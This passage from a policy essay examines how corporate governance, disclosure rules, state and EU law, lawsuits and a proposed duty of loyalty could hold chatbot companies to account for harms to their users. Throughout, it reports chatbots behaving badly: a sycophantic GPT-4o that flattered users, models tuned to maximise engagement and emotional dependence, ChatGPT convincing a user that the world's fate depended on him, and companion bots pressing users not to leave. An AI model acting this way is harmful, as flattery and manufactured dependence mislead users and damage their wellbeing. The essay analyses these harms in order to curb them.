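
The pattern is striking, but Fried and Reiter found only three companies with such guardians, and Anthropic's haven't yet caused a similar crisis. It is also hard to know whether the board's actions made OpenAI less safe. A dispute about where to sell ice cream is weak evidence of whether guardians could prevent harm to a product's own users. Protecting users sometimes costs money, so a loss to investors isn't in itself a sign of failure. Fried and Reiter accept this, and count an arrangement as a clear failure only when the mission suffers too.

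Defenders of Anthropic's structure say it avoids both dangers. The company argues that trustees with no financial stake can weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders'. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who designed the trust, presents the shareholders' power to change it as a "failsafe". The majority required grows over time, so that the trust becomes harder to change as the technology becomes more powerful. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and regard it as a strength. They expect trustees who fear dismissal to avoid unreasonable decisions, and investors to hesitate before dismissing trustees when humanity is really at risk.

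That reasoning is less reassuring for a user who has become too attached to a chatbot. Investors might hesitate to abolish the trust during a public emergency, but nobody would notice if the trustees allowed a profitable update to avoid a dispute.

When Zachary Robinson left the trust in January 2026, Anthropic published a statement in which he said the leadership's commitment to safety had endured as the company grew. His opinion is more credible because he had no financial stake, but a company seldom publishes a departing trustee's complaints.

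In ordinary product decisions, a board seems more likely to do too little than too much. Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that OpenAI's current directors will do anything drastic soon, and think the directors may be tempted to put profit or growth first.

### Safeguards inside the company

To help directors learn about problems in time, a company can separate the people responsible for growth from those responsible for how the model behaves. A separate team isn't enough, since favourable A/B tests outweighed the Model Behavior team's doubts about the flattering GPT-4o. The team also needs its own evidence, including access to usage data, and a way to reach the board without going through the managers whose targets it threatens. Full separation could backfire if the team no longer heard about product changes early enough to test them.

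A company could also tie executives' pay to how users fare. Microsoft set a partial precedent in May 2024, when it said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in security. Users' well-being is harder to measure than security, and the results are easier to manipulate. If a manager's bonus depended on fewer than 5% of users regretting the chatbot's advice, the manager could meet the target either by improving the advice or by surveying happier users, so outside researchers should do the measuring.

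Paying bonuses later would help even without a measure of well-being, at least where users eventually notice the harm. In the earlier retention example, a manager whose bonus depended on two years of use would have chosen the frank chatbot.

A company could also give someone responsible for users the right to veto a release. After the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI promised to let a model's behaviour block a launch. It could publish each year how many launches it had delayed or cancelled for this reason, without naming the models. If the number stayed at zero for several years while users kept finding problems, the veto would clearly not be working.

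Outside advisory councils have a mixed record. OpenAI shelved its plan for erotic conversations after its council on well-being objected, but investors also had doubts, so the council's objection may not have been decisive.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, ignored its advisers more openly. In 2022, it announced plans for Taser-armed drones to stop school shootings, after its AI ethics board voted against a more limited trial. Axon paused the project within days, amid a public outcry, and nine ethics board members resigned. Public resignation is often an advisory council's strongest power, but its members can use it only once. A company could give its council more influence by agreeing to publish the council's advice before acting against it.

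## What can law and mandatory disclosure do?

Law can make it expensive for a company to harm its users and force the company to reveal what it knows about the harm. So far it does both mainly for severe or obvious harm, such as a teenager's suicide or a broken promise. It rarely reaches a chatbot that is slightly too flattering or too hard to stop using, because the people harmed usually can't prove it and often don't know.

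### What companies have to tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This includes its finances, its main risks and any known trends likely to affect its results. If its managers base decisions on a usage figure that matters to investors, the company may have to publish the figure and explain how it is calculated.

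In securities law, harm to users is material only if it could cost shareholders money, so Anthropic's prospectus could mention overreliance only in passing. If users who had become isolated began to cancel their subscriptions or sue, their isolation would belong among the prospectus's risk factors.

Securities law is stricter about half-truths. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle a charge that it had told investors someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that someone already had. An AI company could face a similar charge if it warned that people "could" become dependent on its chatbot when its own records showed that many already were. Companies therefore have a reason to describe their findings honestly, but managers worried about liability also have a reason not to study dependence.

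### The FTC's questions about engagement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can require companies to answer questions that investors don't ask. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement and how they develop and approve characters. The inquiry focused particularly on children. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer.

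These were good questions, but the FTC asked them under a power meant for studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. More than a year later, it doesn't seem to have published a report on the answers. Its last comparable study, of social media and video streaming, took from December 2020 to September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in the middle of 2029. By then, ChatGPT could have gone through three more default models, if each lasted as long as GPT-4o did.

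The FTC has since opened an investigation that could lead to enforcement. It began in the summer of 2026 and covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports by CBS and ABC. Officials were looking into unfair or deceptive acts but hadn't said which. In October the FTC issued subpoenas over safety incidents, according to the headline of CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Nothing public suggests that the investigation is about engagement.

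The law on deception covers companies' promises to users, such as OpenAI's pledge not to optimise for time spent. The FTC could subpoena OpenAI's records and, if they showed that the company was breaking the pledge, treat the pledge as a deceptive claim. However, a company can protect itself by promising less.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Users can't reasonably avoid flattery they don't notice, but substantial injury is harder to show. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a great many people can be substantial, but emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough. It would therefore be easier to show substantial injury if flattery led a user to lose their savings than if it led them to lose touch with their friends. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this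 kind. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it.

### What a useful report would contain

A law could require large chatbot companies to publish a yearly report on how they treat their users. Companies could find ways to make themselves look good in it, so the report's usefulness would depend on the details of the requirements.

| What the company would publish | What outsiders could learn | How the company could look better than it is |
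|---|---|---|
| Optimisation targets: every measure it uses to train models, choose between versions or set bonuses | Whether it rewards anyone for longer or more frequent use | Name an innocent measure that rises with use |
| Results of A/B tests for major releases, including rejected versions | Whether it releases versions that raise use and leave people worse off | Stop measuring how people fare |
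| Heavy use: the share of users above one and three hours a day, by age | Whether growth comes from more people or longer hours | Count each session separately |
| Signs of distress, dependence or delusion, before and after each new model | Whether a new model made things worse | Use a detector that misses most cases |
| Data for independent researchers | Whether the rest of the report is accurate | Admit only friendly researchers |

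Figures on user distress need the most care because a company with a better detector will report more cases. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users in crisis per million. One company's detector finds 90% of them, so it reports 900, while the other's finds 30%, so it reports 300. Newspapers would call the second company safer, which would discourage companies from building good detectors. A regulator could prevent this by testing both detectors on the same conversations, already labelled by clinicians, to measure the share of cases each one finds. Dividing each company's count by that share gives 1,000 for both. The regulator would also have to correct for false alarms.

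Researchers could then run analyses that only the companies can run now, such as comparing similar users before and after a change of model. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms. Chats are more private than most social media posts, so researchers could run their analysis on the company's computers and receive only totals. Companies would object that test results help their rivals. A six-month delay would answer much of that objection, because most results have little commercial use by then.

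### Does disclosure help people who can't act on it?

Mandatory disclosure usually doesn't help users directly. If ChatGPT carried a notice that OpenAI had tuned it partly to bring people back every day, someone asking about a business plan still couldn't tell whether that tuning had affected the answer. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a warning about flattery fails just when it is needed, because people forget it or assume that the present conversation is an exception. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labelling books as sponsored barely weakened a chatbot's influence over which ones people chose.

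Disclosure can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

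But disclosure can work through people other than users. When American food labels had to list trans fats from 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes, although plenty of shoppers never read the labels. Publishing a bad number is embarrassing, and competitors, journalists and health campaigners do read it. A company that had to report a jump in heavy use among 14-year-olds would hear from parents' groups and attorneys general, and would have to explain the figure to engineers it was trying to hire. A yearly report should therefore contain what these readers need, even if it is too technical for most users.

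### Companion chatbot laws in New York and California

New York and California were the first states to write rules for companion chatbots.

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Reminders that the chatbot isn't human | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For anyone it could mislead; for known minors, also every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
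| Suicide and self-harm | The company needs a procedure for detecting it and referring people to help | The company also has to publish its procedure and, from July 2027, report its crisis referrals every year |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation, or for their actual losses if these are higher |

Neither law does much about growth pressure. According to OpenAI, fewer than 2% of teenagers use its version for teens for more than three hours without a break, so a reminder every three hours reaches hardly any of them. An early draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbots more. Legislators removed that requirement, which was the part of the bill aimed most directly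 at engagement.

California's annual count of crisis referrals will also be hard to interpret. If a company reports 50,000 referrals one year and 100,000 the next, more of its users may be in crisis, or its chatbot may have become better at detecting them.

The right to sue is the most useful part of California's SB 243. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that people can sue without waiting for a regulator. If a company failed to remind 50,000 Californian teenagers to take a break, it could in theory owe them $50 million. But each teenager would have to show that the missing reminder injured them, which few could do. New York's attorney general can enforce that state's law without finding an injured user, but it covers only chatbots that remember people, ask unprompted questions about their feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. A company could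 probably avoid the law by dropping the unprompted questions, which would be an acceptable result.

Connecticut has since passed its own law, SB 5, and many other states are working on theirs. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills and warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. Ambrose supports transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, but opposes bans and age checks. Technology companies partly fund the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which published the report, but the argument against bans is still serious. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point in October 2025, when he signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill that he feared would keep minors from using chatbots altogether. However, parental controls don't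 protect children whose accounts list an adult's age.

In October 2025, senators of both parties introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The 2026 bill mentioned earlier targets rewards and notifications instead. A federal law could replace the patchwork of state laws, but it could also override stronger ones.

Rules on conduct work best when an inspector can see a violation. For example, a law could forbid companion chatbots from pressing people to stay after they say goodbye. Any regulator could check this by repeating the test that De Freitas and colleagues ran on companion apps. Companies would look for ways around the rule, such as having the chatbot say "one more thing" when a user tries to leave, but the regulator could add that to the test the following year.

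### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act covers adults as well as children, and is much broader. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four further things are true:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
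- They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 7% would be about $2.8 billion, based on its latest quarterly revenue, annualized.

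Proving a breach is difficult, as the example of the bad business plan shows. Losing one's savings is clearly significant harm, but a regulator would have to show that the praise was purposefully manipulative, and the company could reply that it had only trained its model on people's ratings. The regulator would also have to show that the user wouldn't have gone ahead without the praise, which is hard because people with bad business plans often go ahead anyway. If a chatbot keeps someone talking for ten extra minutes a day, the harm is probably too small to count as significant.

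Experiments could help a regulator show distortion. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a flattering reply, compared with a disapproving one, kept about one person in four from apologising or admitting fault. The experiment does not identify which people were affected, but the ban mentions groups as well as individuals, so evidence of this kind might be enough. The regulator would still need company records to show that the technique was purposeful.

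Privacy law has produced results sooner because it requires less proof. Italy's privacy regulator fined the maker of Replika €5 million under the EU's data protection rules, partly over inadequate age checks. The regulator could establish that the checks were inadequate by trying to sign up, and didn't have to show that Replika had manipulated anyone.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn people about it, was negligent and competed unfairly. Like other suits, it treats the harm as a result of growth pressure. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the suit alleges that OpenAI designed the model to increase the time people spent with it, and that Altman brought its launch forward to compete with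 Google, which left too little time for safety testing. OpenAI replied that its goal is to be helpful, not to hold people's attention. It later argued in court that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The Raines' best evidence of a motive is a change in OpenAI's guidelines for its models. In July 2022, the guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. By May 2024, they barred it from encouraging self-harm but also said it should not "change or quit the conversation". The family's lawyer told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on purpose to "prioritize engagement". He may be right, but someone who cared only about suicidal users might have made the same change, because a flat refusal can leave a desperate person feeling rejected. The complaint also notes that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to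 $300 billion after it released GPT-4o, as the law firm Tyson & Mendes recounts. This shows that OpenAI had a lot to gain, but not why it changed the guidelines.

Later suits make similar claims. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement" and foster emotional dependency. A California court is managing many of the cases together. Its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists one by Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that the fate of the world was in his hands. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July 2026 and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The judge approved a team of lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).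 In a related federal case, a judge refused to wait for the state courts to finish (Daily Journal, 2026).

These rulings are all procedural. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT's design was defective, and the litigation could last for years. OpenAI may also have a First Amendment defence. The widow of one victim of a shooting at Florida State University is arguing in court that the company can't use that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If courts treated a chatbot's answers as protected speech, many of these claims would be much harder to win.

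Another obstacle is that the plaintiff in a civil case has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. In the earlier example, 300,000 ChatGPT users a year would develop psychosis anyway, and ChatGPT raises the risk by a tenth. It would cause 30,000 of the resulting 330,000 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular one would be 9%. None of those 30,000 people could win without evidence about their own case, such as transcripts of the chatbot feeding their delusion. Most products don't leave a record like this. Because chatbots do, people with extreme experiences have a fair chance in court, though people who became a little lonelier have almost none.

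Even so, lawsuits may cost OpenAI too little to change how it behaves. If it lost 50 cases and paid $20 million in each, the $1 billion total would be about nine days' revenue. The greater threat may be discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The Raines' lawyers could ask for records showing how OpenAI chose between versions of GPT-4o, which nobody outside the company has been able to examine. If OpenAI settles first, those records may stay private.

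### The states' own lawsuits

State attorneys general can avoid much of the problem of causation, because they can sue over what a company told people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 in separate but coordinated cases. Florida had already sued in June. The main charge is that OpenAI told people, especially parents, that its products were safe without good grounds for saying so. The states cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app and its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

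In their suits, the states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human feelings as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependence. States made similar claims against Meta, which reached a settlement in August 2026 over teenagers' use of social media. The manipulation claim will be harder to prove than the claims about safety promises. OpenAI can point out that it withdrew the most flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and the states would have to explain why it did so if it wanted sycophancy. Better evidence for the states would be that OpenAI returned to a version it knew was somewhat sycophantic.

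### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI shows that legal pressure can change a small company, but the company may then have little money left to compensate people. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Five months later, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors. In early 2026 it settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, so no higher court ruled on whether the output was protected speech.

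In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, probably only partly because of the lawsuits. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A single $20 million verdict would be a disaster for a company of that size, but anyone who sues it now has to seek payment alongside its other creditors.

The bankruptcy also put users' conversations up for sale. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They say the company holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

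On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs, which the investment firm Octave Advisors backs, as the winner of the auction. Smirks and Pangs will pay over $32 million for the platform if the court approves the sale after hearings on 7 and 8 December. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that Smirks and Pangs will keep the service running and that users' chat histories will move with it. The sale excludes the accounts of under-18s, which is a real concession, although it can't protect children who registered as adults. Adults' private conversations will pass to a new company that has $32 million to earn back.

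### A duty of loyalty to users

Nearly all of these laws require someone to prove harm or a false statement, but a duty of loyalty would not. Lawyers and trustees already owe this duty to the people they serve, and Lange, a philosopher in Munich, argues that companies owe it to long-term users of their chatbots.

The argument starts from three features of the relationship: the company controls the chatbot's behaviour, memory and personality; users can't check whether it uses that control in their interests; and they come to rely on the chatbot as they tell it more and build habits around it. Lange accepts that this isn't enough, since employers also have a lot of control over employees' lives without owing them this kind of loyalty. The difference is that a company offering a chatbot for advice or companionship implicitly promises loyalty, because the chatbot invites trust by behaving as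 if it were on the user's side. Lange argues that the company should have to honour this promise even if its terms of service disclaim it.

Lange derives four duties from this. Loyalty means not putting the company's interests before the user's. Care includes finding out about harm that only the company can detect. Candour means telling users about important changes in advance. Good faith means the company uses its control only for purposes users signed up for.

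A company can breach the duty of loyalty without hurting anyone. If a trustee invests a client's money in a business she secretly profits from, she has done wrong even if the client gets rich, because the client was entitled to a judgement free of her interests. Likewise, a company would be in breach if it chose its chatbot's tone to increase retention, even if no one could show that users suffered. This would remove the need to prove harm, which is the hardest part of the cases above.

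For Lange, loyalty requires a company to train on signals that really track users' benefit. Ratings track it imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal when the company knows that the ratings mislead it and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement. By this standard, the release of the flattering GPT-4o looks more like a failure of care than of loyalty. Going back to the previous version, which was also sycophantic, would have been disloyal if OpenAI had done it to protect its usage figures, but it reportedly did so for better mathematics and coding, which would not be disloyal.

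A company with such a conflict should eliminate it if possible. Otherwise, it should neutralise it by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who shape the model, recording the reasons for each decision and letting independent reviewers inspect those records. If neither works, it has to stop the activity.

### Objections to a duty of loyalty

Some critics find such a duty too vague, and Lange's wording supports their objection. It forbids choices that "primarily subordinate" users' welfare, and acting on commercial factors when doing so "exclusively" trades users' interests against the company's. Hardly any product decision does that, since a company that adds a closing question to every answer, for example, can always say that some people find it useful. A legislature could reduce the vagueness by listing practices that count as disloyal unless the company proves otherwise,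 such as paying managers bonuses based on how much time users spend with the product.

Cost is a smaller problem for OpenAI than for a start-up with ten employees, which could not easily keep two separate teams. But Lange's last resort could hurt everyone. According to the paper, it is hard to separate engagement from what companies train their models to do using current methods. If they can't be separated at all, a strict reading would require companies to stop offering many of today's chatbots, including ones that do people a lot of good. The duty of care also has a drawback for users, because the company has to watch them more closely to detect gradual harm.

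Jack Balkin proposed that online platforms should owe their users duties of this kind. In a 2019 response, Lina Khan and David Pozen questioned whether directors who owe loyalty to shareholders could also be loyal to users when the business depends on exploiting users' attention. This objection has a legal answer. Directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, and banks that have shareholders manage trust funds for clients. Directors of public benefit corporations are already supposed to consider users. But a company that depends on advertising would have a constant incentive to test the duty's limits. Khan and Pozen also feared that a weak duty would replace stronger regulation. Lange says the duty should complement such regulation.

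The duty of good faith could even restrict changes meant to help users. Lange imagines a company that makes its chatbot push back more because it believes this is better for people, announces the change in advance, and expects to lose some engagement. Lange says this would still wrong existing users, even if the company were right, because they never agreed to let it decide what is good for them. People who protested against the loss of GPT-4o would agree. But a company would then need special justification to correct an overly flattering chatbot for existing users, though it would have needed none to release that chatbot to new users. Lange would make an exception for real safety reasons, and suggests letting users choose their settings where possible. A frank default that people can turn off would probably satisfy both sides.

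Some evidence from finance suggests that a duty of loyalty can help. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, in American states whose courts impose such a duty on brokers with sales in states whose courts don't. The duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. But nobody can calculate the value of advice about a marriage the way courts and researchers can calculate what an annuity is worth. Judges in chatbot cases would instead have to look at how the company made its decisions, so the duty would have little effect unless the law also made companies keep records of those decisions and hand them over.
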